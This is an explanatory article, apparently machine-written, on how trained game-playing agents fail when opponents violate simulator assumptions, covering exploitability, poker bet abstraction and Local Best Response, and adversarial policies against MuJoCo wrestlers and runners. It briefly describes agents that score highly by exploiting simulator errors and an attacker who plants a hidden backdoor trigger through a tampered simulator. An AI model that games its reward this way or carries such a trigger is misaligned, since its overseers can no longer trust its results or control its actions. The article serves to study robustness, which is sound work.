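# Simulator assumptions as exploitable weaknesses of trained agents

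## What a simulator assumes and how an opponent can break it

A simulator is a program that supplies an artificial agent with its training experience: the rules, the physics, what the agent observes, and the other players. A simulator assumption is anything that is true throughout training but may not be true afterwards. Some assumptions are deliberate, as when a programmer leaves out a rare rule to save computing time. Others are accidental, as when no training opponent happens to try a certain move. Researchers have used simulators to train agents to play poker, Go and video games, to walk on four legs, and to drive. Some of the game-playing agents outplay the best people in the world, but a few of these lose to opponents who do something odd. It is less clear whether anyone can predict what such an opponent will do from a list of the simulator's assumptions.

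### How an agent learns in a simulator

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the training loop. At each step, the agent receives an observation, often of only part of the situation, and chooses an action. The simulator computes the next state from the current state and everyone's actions, and returns a reward, such as +1 for a win. The learning algorithm then adjusts the agent to raise the total reward it can expect, usually counting later rewards a little less than earlier ones. The result is a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions.

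A competitive game also needs an opponent. The simplest is a scripted one, but *AgilePE* (2026), a study of drones that pursue and evade one another, warns that policies trained this way often overfit to a narrow range of behaviour and cope badly with strategies they did not face in training. The usual alternative is self-play, in which the agent trains against current or earlier copies of itself, so the opponent improves as the agent does. The simulated wrestlers and goalkeepers that Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked in *Adversarial Policies* had trained against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps.

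Self-play should arguably produce agents that opponents can't exploit. Idealised versions of it provably converge on unexploitable play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) also points out that self-play tends to uncover exploits that are easy to find, so training removes them.

In practice, self-play visits far fewer states than idealised self-play would. *Learning Self-Game-Play Agents for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2019) tracked a small game with 4,257 possible states. On average, a run of self-play visited at most about 1,500 of them, or 35%, and fewer once learning had converged. The paper treats this narrowing as an advantage because the program stops spending effort on irrelevant states. That is reasonable if those states are also irrelevant against the next opponent. In Go, which has roughly 10^172 possible states, the fraction visited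 is effectively zero. A network still produces a move in a position unlike any from training, by extrapolating from positions that resemble it. But no reward has corrected that extrapolation, so a high training score is weak evidence of its quality.

Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) notes a related gap in game theory, which is that an equilibrium does not determine what to do after a sequence of moves that equilibrium play never reaches. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an exact equilibrium policy keeps its guarantee even then, because by definition the opponent cannot do better by deviating. A network that only approximates such a policy, and has no experience of the unreached positions, may have no guarantee there.

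### Four kinds of assumption

Simulator assumptions can be grouped by subject: rules and scoring, the actions open to an opponent, how opponents usually behave, and physics and sensing.

A simulator's assumptions can include rules and scoring, as in Go. Human players remove hopeless ("dead") stones from the board before counting at the end of a game. Most computer Go environments skip that step, as Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) note in *Approximate Exploitability*, and count every stone that remains. A program that learned when to stop playing under one convention may stop at the wrong moment under the other.

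A simulator may limit the actions open to an opponent. For example, a poker program may practise against only a few bet sizes, a simplification poker researchers call a betting abstraction, and then play a person who can bet any number of chips.

Assumptions about how opponents usually behave are less visible because nobody writes them down. They concern moves that the rules and the simulator allow but training partners seldom make. If every evader a pursuit drone chased in training fled in a straight line, its policy has had no practice with one that doubles back.

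The remaining assumptions concern physics and sensing. For example, most simulators assume that an action takes effect at once, but real mechanical parts lag (*A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, 2025). Engineers often respond with domain randomisation, which randomly varies the simulator's physics, noise and disturbances during training.

Robotics researchers tend to divide the subject differently. That survey and *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) both sort the gap between simulator and reality by the part of the learning loop in which it arises: observation, action, transition (how one state leads to the next) or reward. This works well for a robot acting alone, but with an opponent present it blurs the difference between a change in the physics and a change in the opponent's behavior. In the formula in Murphy's overview, the probability of each next state, from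 one agent's point of view, is an average over what the other players might do, weighted by their policies. A new opponent therefore changes those probabilities just as a change in the physics would, even though the rules and laws of motion stay the same. The difference matters because an opponent, unlike friction, can act specifically to make a robot fall.

### Broken rules, rare moves and plain weaknesses

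People use "exploiting the simulator" to describe three different kinds of defeat. In the first, the opponent relies on something the simulator made impossible, such as an unlisted bet, an extra action or a different way of counting the score. In the second, the opponent makes a legal move that rarely came up in training. In the third, the agent is bad at something for reasons that no assumption about the simulator explains.

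The Go agent in Timbers and colleagues' experiments shows how easily these can be confused. The agent, modeled on AlphaZero (DeepMind's method of combining self-play with search), lost to a trained attacker because of how the computer scored finished games. A human referee would have removed the attacker's dead stones and given the agent the win. But the agent had trained under the same computer scoring rule, so a broken rule does not explain the loss. The attacker steered the game to nearly full boards on which passing loses, while the agent's network predicted a certain win. Timbers and colleagues' best guess is that self-play had produced such boards only at its very start, and the network had since forgotten what it learned from them. If that is right, the attacker won by using legal moves to reach a rare kind of position.

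Ladders in Go are the standard example of a weakness that the simulator's assumptions don't explain. In a ladder, one player threatens capture move after move while the fleeing stones zigzag across the board, and a single stone far away can decide who wins. Teachers show ladders to beginners, yet ELF OpenGo, a program that won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals, often mishandled them, according to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025). Ladders are also common. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) gathered 1,655,000 examples from one collection of games, and its tests also found that AlphaZero-like programs struggle to recognise ladders fully. One could reply that strong self-play seldom plays a ladder out, because both sides foresee the result, which would make this more like a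 weakness against rare moves. The remedy used in KataGo, a later and stronger program, suggests otherwise. Its developer gave the network a hand-made input that marks which stones a ladder can capture, and did not change the rules of the simulated game.

Two related problems do not involve this kind of opponent. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) discusses "simulator exploitation", in which the learning agent itself gets an artificially high score from small errors in the simulator and then fails in the real world. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who tampers with the simulator during training so that a hidden trigger later makes the agent take an action the attacker chose.

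### Measuring how badly a policy can lose

In the attacks Gleave and colleagues study, an adversary controls the opponent of a trained agent, the victim. The victim's policy stays frozen, as it would in safety-critical work, where engineers usually stop changing a model once they have validated it. An adversarial policy is a way of acting in the shared environment, chosen or trained to make this particular victim perform badly. The adversary can affect what the victim observes only by acting in that environment.

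Once the victim is frozen, the attacker faces an ordinary single-player learning problem. Game theorists call its ideal solution the best response: the strategy that does best against one fixed opponent. In a two-player zero-sum game, where the payoffs always cancel, there is also a game value, the average payoff that an optimal player can guarantee against anybody. Exploitability compares the two:

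exploitability = game value − the policy's average payoff against its best response

An optimal policy has exploitability 0. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) uses an equivalent form of this one-player definition. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) and Timbers and colleagues instead average over the players, so exploitability figures from different papers are not always comparable.

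The simplest reason to judge a policy by its worst opponent, given in *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), is that nobody knows during self-play whom the policy will eventually face. Ordinary matches can also badly understate how exploitable a policy is. In Leduc poker, a miniature game with six cards, Timbers and colleagues pitted a near-optimal program against an agent trained by a common reinforcement-learning method. The program won by 0.72 points a game, only 30% of what a best response would have won. Summed over both seats, the trained agent's losses to a best response came to 4.78, slightly worse than the 4.74 lost by a player choosing moves at random.

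Computing exploitability exactly requires a pass through the whole game tree, which is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, with about 10^14 decision points, and infeasible for Go. In practice, researchers train an attacker and treat its winnings as a lower bound on exploitability. This can prove that an agent has a weakness, but a failed attack is little evidence that it has none. Timbers and colleagues' attacker learned to beat an early version of a chess agent but failed against later versions. They attribute the failures to the attacker never winning, which left it nothing to learn from. With enough training, attackers do tend to succeed. In *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026), an exploiter eventually won more than half its games against policies from every method in the comparison, including league training, which prepares an agent against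 a whole population of opponents.

Exploitability is also a coarse measure. A strong chess player with one losing line and a player who always resigns get the same score, because a best response beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest asking how much training the attacker needed.

Non-transitive results can help distinguish an attack from superior play. Results are non-transitive when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Self-play assumes this doesn't happen. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that the method treats a win over the latest copy as progress against all the earlier ones. Wang and colleagues use non-transitivity as a test. Their adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and human amateurs beat the adversary. Without that last result, the adversary might simply have been a better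 Go player than KataGo.

### Matching pennies with a third move

Matching pennies, a game small enough to solve by hand, shows how an omission in the simulator can make an agent lose. Each player secretly chooses heads or tails. The agent wins 1 point if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose training has taught the agent to choose heads or tails with equal probability. It then averages 0 points whatever the opponent does, and no policy can guarantee more, so its exploitability is 0, as every test inside the simulator will confirm.

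In the real game, however, the opponent may also stand the coin on its edge. The payoffs to the agent are:

| | Opponent: heads | Opponent: tails | Opponent: edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent: heads | +1 | −1 | −3 |
| Agent: tails | −1 | +1 | +1 |

If the opponent plays edge, the 50/50 policy earns −3 half the time and +1 half the time, an average of −1. Edge is the opponent's best response because heads and tails still average 0.

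To find how much of this loss is due to the policy, let p be the probability that the agent plays heads. Its average payoff is 2p − 1 against heads, 1 − 2p against tails and 1 − 4p against edge. The agent wants the smallest of these to be as large as possible. As p rises, the payoff against heads goes up and the payoff against edge goes down, so the agent does best where they are equal. Solving 2p − 1 = 1 − 4p gives p = 1/3, where both payoffs are −1/3. The agent gets +1/3 against tails, so its worst-case payoff is −1/3. The opponent can also hold the agent to −1/3 by playing heads two times in three and edge one time in three, because both of the agent's moves then average −1/3. The game value is therefore −1/3, and the exploitability of the 50/50 policy is −1/3 − (−1) = 2/3. Of the full point the policy loses per round, even an optimal agent would lose a third under the new rule, and the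 other two thirds come from training without that rule.

Changing one payoff removes the harm. If the agent still gets −3 for playing heads against edge but gets +3 for playing tails, the 50/50 policy averages 0 against edge. The opponent then gains nothing by using edge, and exploitability stays at 0, even though the simulator leaves out just as much as in the first version. More generally, a new move hurts the 50/50 policy only if the agent's two payoffs against it add up to less than zero.

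Suppose instead that edge gives −1 whatever the agent does. The agent loses a point every round, but its exploitability is 0 because no other policy would lose less. Retraining therefore cannot reduce the loss. Because of the omission, the designer could not see that the game was a bad one for the agent.

### When is a failure predictable?

Almost any defeat looks predictable afterwards, so we can use three questions to test the claim that agents fail predictably where their simulators were wrong.

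In matching pennies, someone could have predicted the attack from the assumption alone by comparing the two lists of moves, noticing the move "edge", and adding up its payoffs. In their Go experiment, Timbers and colleagues explained the attack only after watching the attacker win, and they offered the explanation as a guess. A prediction should specify the assumption, the move and the expected damage before any search for attacks begins. "The agent may do badly in unfamiliar positions" is too general to predict an attack, because it is true of every agent.

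Comparing an attack with random novelty tests whether the particular assumption matters, since an agent may do badly against anything unfamiliar. The 50/50 policy loses an average of a third of a point per round to an opponent who picks heads, tails and edge at random, but a full point to one who always plays edge. Gleave and colleagues made the same comparison in their robot games by including opponents that moved at random or lay motionless.

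Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, compared random and learned attacks that delete some of the victim's legal moves. In a 40-card version of Leduc poker, the victim lost 0.09 points a hand with no deletions, 0.63 when deletions were random and 3.00 when the attacker had learned which moves to delete. Part of such a gap may come from deleting more moves, but when Kujur had both attackers interfere at the same number of decision points in the six-card game, the learned attack still did over twice the damage (−2.32 against −1.03). Some deletions did no harm. In a chase on a small grid, a victim that could never move up scored as well as before because it took another route, and in a resource-gathering game the same handicap improved its score. The attacker in these tests controls the environment, so it has more power than an ordinary opponent in the game. Kujur also reports payoffs rather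 than exploitability, so some of the loss may have been unavoidable under any policy, as in the version of matching pennies where the player gets −1 whatever they do.

The obvious repair is adversarial training, in which the designer trains the victim further on the attacks already found, but it can fail against an adaptive attack, meaning a new attack developed against the victim after its defence is in place. If the designer trains the matching-pennies agent further using only opponents who play edge, the agent learns to answer with tails every time and earns +1 per round. When an opponent switches to heads, the agent loses 1 point every round. Its exploitability is 2/3, the same as before the repair. Playing heads one time in three survives adaptive attacks, because no opponent can win more than a third of a point per round from it on average. Robust optimisation, which looks for the policy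 with the best worst case over a stated set of possibilities, would find that policy, but only if someone had put edge into the set.

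## Poker programs and bets their training left out

Programmers deliberately left some legal moves out of training for no-limit poker, and they can list exactly which ones. Most of the research uses heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game in which a player can bet any whole number of chips up to all they have left. Until about 2017, the strongest programs trained on a version of the game that allowed only a few bet sizes.

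Each player holds two private cards and combines them with shared cards that the dealer turns face up: three at once (the flop), then one (the turn), then one more (the river). The players bet before the flop and after each of these steps, so a hand has up to four betting rounds. A player can fold, call or raise. Before the betting starts, one player must put in a fixed bet called the big blind, and the other must put in half as much. In most research matches the big blind is 100 chips and both players start every hand with 20,000. Researchers report results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/hand). A player who always folds immediately loses a big blind half the time and half a big blind the rest of the time, an average loss of 750 mbb/hand.

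### Solving a smaller game

According to *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016), no-limit hold'em has more than 10^160 decision points, while limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of every bet, has about 10^14. Researchers had essentially solved the limit game by 2015, using over 900 processor-years and 11 terabytes of storage, but that approach is infeasible for the no-limit game. For no-limit, they instead solved an abstraction, a smaller game with fewer distinctions or actions, and used its solution to play the full game.

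Card abstraction groups hands of similar strength and potential, and the program plays every hand in a group the same way. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes a test game in which a player can face 1,286,792 different situations on the flop for each sequence of bets. The coarsest abstraction sorted these into 200 groups. Betting abstraction shortens the list of bets, usually to a few fractions of the pot. A very short list has four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything ("all in").

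The program then finds a near-optimal strategy for the small game, usually with some form of counterfactual regret minimisation. This method repeatedly plays the game against itself and, at each decision, shifts probability towards the actions that would have done better so far. It ran for several months on 961 processor cores for Claudico, a 2015 program.

The small game is the program's simulator. Its assumptions limit what an opponent can do (betting abstraction) and what the program can observe about its own hand (card abstraction).

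### Translating an unlisted bet

When a real opponent bets an amount not on the list, the solution to the small game contains no reply. The usual remedy was action translation, which treats the bet as a nearby listed one. Hard translation always maps a given bet to the same listed bet, while soft translation chooses at random between the two nearest.

Claudico used a soft version called the pseudo-harmonic mapping, which its designers derived from exact solutions of simplified poker games. Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, gives the formula. If the opponent bets x, and the nearest listed bets are A below it and B above it, all as fractions of the pot, then the program treats the bet as A with probability

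f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

and otherwise as B. Suppose the list contains half the pot and the whole pot, and the opponent bets three quarters of the pot. Then f = (0.25 × 1.5) / (0.5 × 1.75) = 3/7, so the program treats the bet as a half-pot bet three times in seven and as a full-pot bet four times in seven. It is wrong either way, and the error carries over into the next round.

Say the pot is 3,200 chips after the first round. The opponent bets three quarters of the pot on the flop and again on the turn, and the program calls both times. With probability 9/49, or about 18%, it treats both bets as half-pot bets:

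| | Real pot | Pot in the program's small game |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flop bet | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| After the flop bet and call | 8,000 | 6,400 |
| After the turn bet and call | 20,000 | 12,800 |

On the river the opponent goes all in. The program has put in 10,000 of its 20,000 chips in the real game, so it must pay another 10,000 for a chance at a final pot of 40,000, and calling is profitable if it wins more than 25% of the time. In the small game it has put in only 6,400, so a call costs 13,600 and needs a 34% chance of winning. If its hand wins 30% of the time, calling is worth 0.3 × 40,000 − 10,000 = 2,000 chips more than folding, but a program that relies on the small game's pot will fold. The opponent gains those 2,000 chips, or 20 big blinds, from the program's error about the pot, without holding better cards or bluffing more skilfully.

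### Claudico's misjudged pots

Claudico made this mistake against people. Between April 24 and May 8, 2015, it played 80,000 hands in Pittsburgh against Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk, four of the game's best specialists. An earlier version had beaten every other entry to win the 2014 computer poker competition. The humans won by 732,713 chips, or about 92 mbb/hand, which was statistically significant at the 90% level but not the 95%.

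Ganzfried, who built Claudico with Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, describes two of the hands. In one, translation had mapped an opponent's raise before the flop to a smaller one. Claudico held an ace and a four of the same suit and had put in close to 10,000 chips, but it looked up a strategy for a player who had put in around 7,000, and it folded. It needed to win about 25% of the time to justify a call, and it would have won about 33% of the time against the human's pair of nines. In the other hand, a human raised on the flop by slightly less than the smallest listed raise. Translation had only about a 3% chance of treating this raise as a call, but it did. Claudico later folded a strong hand to an all-in bet after putting in three quarters of its chips.

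After the match, Polk reviewed both hands with Ganzfried and agreed that the plays would have been reasonable if the pot had been as small as the program recorded. Ganzfried calls this mismatch the "off-tree problem" because the play has left the tree of listed actions. He argues that a better mapping or a better-chosen list would reduce the problem but not eliminate it, since any list short enough to make the game solvable has wide gaps. Some University of Alberta programs tried to return to the tree by making a bet that corrected the pot size, even when that bet was otherwise poor.

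Claudico already avoided the problem on the river, where it solved the rest of the hand afresh from the real pot. Polk thought its river play was its strongest feature. Both folds came in earlier rounds, where Claudico had no such solver.

We can't tell from the score how much of the loss came from unlisted bets. Each error was improbable, but Ganzfried expected such errors to add up against people who deliberately look for them. He had the impression that Polk saw them as Claudico's biggest weakness. Claudico also had trouble with grouped cards. When three spades are on the table, a worthless hand with a spade is better for a huge bluff than one without, because the opponent is then less likely to hold a flush. Claudico's river solver put both hands in the same group. Claudico's designers removed the largest bets partway through the match for this reason, although Kim later told Ganzfried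 that Claudico had been making money on those bets, according to the players' own analysis.

### Measuring the damage with Local Best Response

Exploitability is a better measure than a match, but nobody can compute it exactly for full no-limit hold'em. Lisý and Bowling devised Local Best Response (LBR), an attacker that needs little computation and whose winnings give a lower bound on exploitability. For any hand the program might hold, LBR can look up the probability that the program would take each action. It then plays ordinary hands of poker as follows.

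1. LBR tracks which cards the program may be holding. There are 1,326 two-card hands, and at the start LBR gives equal probability to all those that don't conflict with its own cards. After each action by the program, it multiplies the probability of each hand by the chance that the program would take that action with that hand, then rescales the results to add up to one. It keeps every hand separate, with no grouping.
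2. It works out the value of calling. If w is its chance of winning against those hands once all the shared cards are out, calling is worth w × pot − (1 − w) × amount to call. Folding is worth 0.
3. It works out the value of each bet on a list of its own. For each one, it computes the probability f that the program folds, and its chance w′ of winning against the hands that don't fold. The bet is worth f × pot + (1 − f) × [w′ × (pot + bet) − (1 − w′) × (amount to call + bet)].
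4. It takes the action with the highest value, or folds if nothing is worth more than 0.

Suppose the pot is 1,000, there is nothing to call, and LBR wins 40% of the time. Checking (passing without a bet) is worth 400. If LBR bets 1,000, the program folds 60% of its hands, and LBR beats the rest 25% of the time. The bet is worth 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × (0.25 × 2,000 − 0.75 × 1,000) = 500, so LBR bets.

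LBR looks only one action ahead, because it assumes that nobody will bet again after that. The best response to a player who always calls is to wait for the last card and then go all in with the better hand, which wins about 50 big blinds per hand. When LBR could bet from the start, it went all in as soon as it was ahead and won only 34. When Lisý and Bowling made it check or call through the first two rounds, it won 49. They used the same restriction for their most damaging tests of real programs. Since LBR plays legal poker, it can't win more on average than a true best response would.

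The most informative test used a program with no card abstraction, whose small game had only the four actions above: fold, call, pot-sized bet and all in. An exact best response limited to the same four actions won only 90 mbb/hand against it, and LBR with the same limit lost 536. Lisý and Bowling then gave LBR 56 bet sizes, from a twentieth of the pot up to all in. The program lost 2,403 mbb/hand with hard translation and about 1,981, give or take 224, with soft translation. Either figure is more than two and a half times what it would lose by folding every hand. LBR still won 1,849 mbb/hand against hard translation when it could bet only the minimum, two, four or eight times the pot, or all in.

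The program, its strategy and its knowledge of the cards were the same throughout, so the extra loss comes from the unlisted bets and the translation that handled them. This extra loss is more than 20 times the 90 that anyone testing inside the small game would have found. Programmers had written translation routines because they expected bets that weren't on the list, but the size of the loss was harder to foresee than the attack itself.

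Lisý and Bowling did not test an opponent who chose unlisted bets at random, so we can't say exactly how much of the program's losses came only from the bets being unfamiliar. Some indirect evidence suggests that the choice of bets matters. When LBR could use its 56 sizes from the first round, it bet too early and won 1,607 instead of 2,403, although the bets were just as unfamiliar to the program.

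### Grouped cards did more harm in competition programs

Unlike the experimental full-card program, competition programs grouped cards as well as bets, and the missing bets mattered much less for them. The table gives LBR's winnings in mbb/hand when it could bet only in the last two rounds.

| Program | Pot-sized and all-in bets only | The program's own listed bets | 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
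| Hyperborean 2013 | 4,040 | 4,743 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 3,852 | 4,789 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 | unknown list | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 2,597 | unknown list | 3,302 |
| Full-card program | −536 | −536 | 2,403 |

LBR won 4,789 mbb/hand against Hyperborean 2014, a University of Alberta program, without making any unlisted bets, so the program never had to translate one. Lisý and Bowling attribute the loss to card abstraction, because recent competition programs had generally come close to solving their small games. Adding unlisted bets raised LBR's winnings by about 7% against the 2013 version but not at all against the 2014 version. Slumbot and Act1, which finished second and third in the 2016 competition, almost always had the pot-sized and all-in bets on their lists, so most of their losses also occurred without translation.

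A missing action isn't necessarily a program's largest weakness, just as the extra move did no harm in one version of matching pennies. Someone who looked only at the list of bets would have predicted a real weakness in Hyperborean 2014 and missed a larger one. But the table can't show that unlisted bets were harmless there, since an attacker that looked further ahead might have won more with them. LBR won less from Slumbot with 56 bet sizes than with two, which a true best response could never do.

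The full-card program also played with half the usual number of chips (100 big blinds), so its 2,403 isn't directly comparable with the other figures. Comparisons within a row are safer. They suggest a trade-off between cards and bets, because a program's memory is limited. A program that distinguishes every hand has room for only a very short list of bets, and fitting a longer list means grouping its cards. Lisý and Bowling concluded that getting close to optimal play would take a substantially different approach.

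These weaknesses had not shown up in ordinary matches. The top three programs of 2016 were separated by less than 24 mbb/hand when they played one another, but LBR won over 3,000 mbb/hand from each of the two it tested. Act1 lost to Slumbot head to head, yet LBR won less from Act1 than from Slumbot.

### Solving the hand again after an unlisted bet

A different approach, nested subgame solving, extends what Claudico had done on the river. Whenever the opponent makes a bet that the program's training left out, the program computes a new strategy for the rest of the hand, starting from the actual bet.

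This is harder in poker than in chess because the players can't see each other's cards. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the difficulty with a coin toss. Player 1 looks at the result in secret, then either sells the coin or plays on. If she plays on, player 2 guesses how it landed, winning a dollar if right and losing a dollar if wrong. Selling earns player 1 50 cents if the coin shows heads and costs her 50 cents if it shows tails. Player 2 should then guess heads 25% of the time, because that makes playing on worth as much to player 1 as selling, whichever way the coin landed. If the sale values are swapped, player 2 should guess heads 75% of the time. The guessing game is the same in both cases, but the right strategy for it depends on what player 1 would have got by selling.

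After an unlisted bet, the program builds a new small game that begins just after that bet and has the correct pot. For each hand the opponent might hold, it estimates how much the opponent could have earned by keeping to listed actions. In the new game, the opponent can take that amount instead of playing on. Solving this game pushes the program towards a reply that leaves the opponent no better off for making the unlisted bet. If the opponent makes another unlisted bet later in the hand, the program repeats the process. The quality of the reply depends on how good the estimates are, but Brown and Sandholm found that even a crude abstraction produces good ones.

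They measured the gain in a version of hold'em that ends after the flop round, which is small enough for exact calculation. The opponent could bet 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the pot. The program's list of bet sizes left out 0.75, as in the worked example above, and there was no card abstraction. With pseudo-harmonic translation, the program's exploitability was 1,465 mbb/hand. Five versions of nested solving reduced that to between 119.1 and 150.2 mbb/hand, and the best version removed about 92% of it.

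Brown and Sandholm computed a new best response against each version, so the repaired program faced an adaptive attack. It held up well, although the test covered a small game with a single missing bet size.

Libratus, Brown and Sandholm's next program for the full game, computed a new strategy for the rest of the hand when play reached the third betting round, and again after every later bet by the opponent. It also didn't need to group cards during those rounds. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four top specialists, who shared a $200,000 prize according to their results, and it won by 147 mbb/hand. Claudico had lost by about 92 mbb/hand less than two years earlier. Libratus had other improvements, and a win over four people doesn't measure exploitability, but these opponents had 20 days and a financial incentive to find a weakness.

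Libratus still relied on a strategy computed in advance for the first two rounds, where far more of the hand is left to solve. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) removed that restriction by solving only a limited number of moves ahead. A program could then compute a fresh reply from the start of a hand and no longer needed translation.

### Poker programs in 2026

Later programs mostly still calculate with a short list of bets but no longer depend on it when the opponent makes a bet that isn't on it. RL-CFR (Li, Fang and Huang, 2024) learns which bet sizes to consider in each situation, up to three besides all in, and uses nested solving when an opponent bets something different. It beat Slumbot by 84 mbb/hand. It also beat an opponent that considered a fixed list of six sizes, by 23 mbb/hand and with about two thirds of the computing time, so a well-chosen short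 list can be better than a longer one.

GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program, computes its strategy during play for any bet size. In 2022 it beat Slumbot by 194 mbb/hand over 150,000 hands. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) use it as the standard opponent in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*. They say that Slumbot's limited list of actions leaves it open to exploitation and that GTO Wizard AI's exploitability is close to zero, but they report no measurement of the latter.

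General-purpose language models play poker without a list of bets or a poker simulator. The best one in that benchmark, GPT-5.3, lost to GTO Wizard AI by 160 mbb/hand. Two months later, *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) gave language models a library of rules written by expert players, and GPT-5.5 then lost by 57. That loss is much smaller than Slumbot's 194, but it is little evidence of how such a model would do against someone trying to exploit it, because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adjust to its opponents. Provost and colleagues think language models are probably very exploitable because they play too predictably.

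A program can also be trained without the list. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, used self-play to train a network that drew its bets from five bell curves, whose centres and widths it learned, so in principle it could make any bet. In early runs, each new version beat the older ones, but results against Slumbot got much worse. The researchers traced this to bets that the network had stopped trying in self-play, although the simulator still allowed them. Without practice against those bets, the network had become worse at responding to them.

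They responded by making the network pick one of its betting options at random 1% of the time and by limiting how unlikely any option could become. After four days of training, the program was level with Slumbot, since its lead of 13.5 mbb/hand was within the margin of error of 36.7. It used no subgame solving during play, although the same three researchers had already adapted that technique to this kind of learning in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026).

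It is still unclear whether the new program can handle bets chosen to exploit it. Kubíček and colleagues ran LBR against it and report a value of −1,622.7, but they don't make clear which side lost. If the program lost, it did more than twice as badly as it would have by folding every hand. If LBR lost, the result is only weak evidence that the program can handle such bets, because LBR could bet only the size of the pot or all in. The full-card program of 2016 also beat LBR under those conditions, but lost 2,403 mbb/hand when LBR could bet other amounts.

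## Simulated wrestlers and runners beaten by opponents that fall down

Poker programmers knew exactly which bets they had left out of training, but nobody had such a list for the simulated sports that Gleave and colleagues attacked, because opponents there could always move in any way their bodies allowed. Their 2019 study was the first to demonstrate adversarial policies in zero-sum games. Behzadan and Munir had already tested self-driving cars against a hostile car, but even an optimal driving policy may be exploitable, so Gleave and colleagues chose games where one side's gain is the other's loss. The agents they attacked were small networks from 2017, but the study is still useful because it tested several explanations for why the attack worked.

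### Four games and their training opponents

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, built the games in the MuJoCo physics simulator and released the trained players. Gleave and colleagues used some of these players as victims. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a line behind a blocker. In Kick and Defend, a kicker takes a penalty against a goalkeeper. In Sumo Humans, two wrestlers try to knock each other down or out of a round ring. The players in these three games have humanoid bodies with 17 powered joints. Sumo Ants is the same contest as Sumo Humans, but between four-legged bodies. All players can observe the positions of their own joints and their opponent's.

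For the first 10–15% of training, players earned small rewards at every step for basic skills such as standing and walking forward. After that, only the result of the game counted. Each player faced randomly chosen old versions of its opponent, because when Bansal and colleagues used only the latest version, one side got so far ahead that the other never recovered.

The scoring discouraged opponents from lying down. A blocker that stopped the runner got 1,000 points if it was standing at the end, but 0 if it had fallen. A successful goalkeeper got 500 extra points for staying upright, because this made its defending look more realistic. Someone reading these rules in 2017 could have identified the assumption that a good opponent stays on its feet. The runners had probably met fallen blockers, since the old versions included beginners that could barely stand, but those blockers weren't lying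 down as a tactic.

### Turning the game into a single-player problem

Gleave and colleagues write the attacker's single-player problem by treating the frozen victim's action, a_v, as one more random event. If s is the current state and a_α is the adversary's action, then:

T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_v)

R′_α(s, a_α, s′) = R_α(s, a_α, a_v, s′)

with a_v drawn at random from π_v(· | s)

Here T gives the probabilities of each next state s′, R_α is the adversary's reward, and π_v is the victim's policy. The attacker looks for the policy that gives the highest expected value of

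R′_α(step 0) + γ R′_α(step 1) + γ² R′_α(step 2) + …

where γ is 0.99, so a win 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

Even an attacker who knew the physics perfectly would not know T_α, because it depends on the victim's hidden network, so the attacker has to learn by playing. The adversary started with random behaviour, received a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or a tie, and adjusted its policy with proximal policy optimisation, a common learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at each update. Training ran for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victims' training, and took about eight hours on four processor cores. Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries against each victim and used the best one for their main comparisons.

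Starting from random behaviour was important. Gleave said in an interview with Filan (2020) that when they started from one of the victim's ordinary opponents instead, further training did not improve it. The two players had reached a local equilibrium, where small changes to the opponent's style didn't help it. More self-play of the same kind would probably not have exposed the weakness either. Gleave had not expected a random start to work, since a beginner almost never beats a competent victim, but his collaborator Michael Dennis kept trying.

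### A blocker that never stands up

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary lies contorted on the ground and never touches the runner, yet the runner falls over. The adversary won 86% of 1,000 games, while the normal blocker won 47%. The adversarial goalkeeper in Kick and Defend doesn't stand up either. MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* describes a kicker that dances sideways in response, waves one arm and falls over.

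To find out why the runner lost, Gleave and colleagues blindfolded it. They kept its network unchanged but replaced the part of its input that describes the opponent's position with constant values, typical of the start of a game. The blocker then won the following shares of games:

| | Runner that sees its opponent | Blindfolded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | at most 1% |

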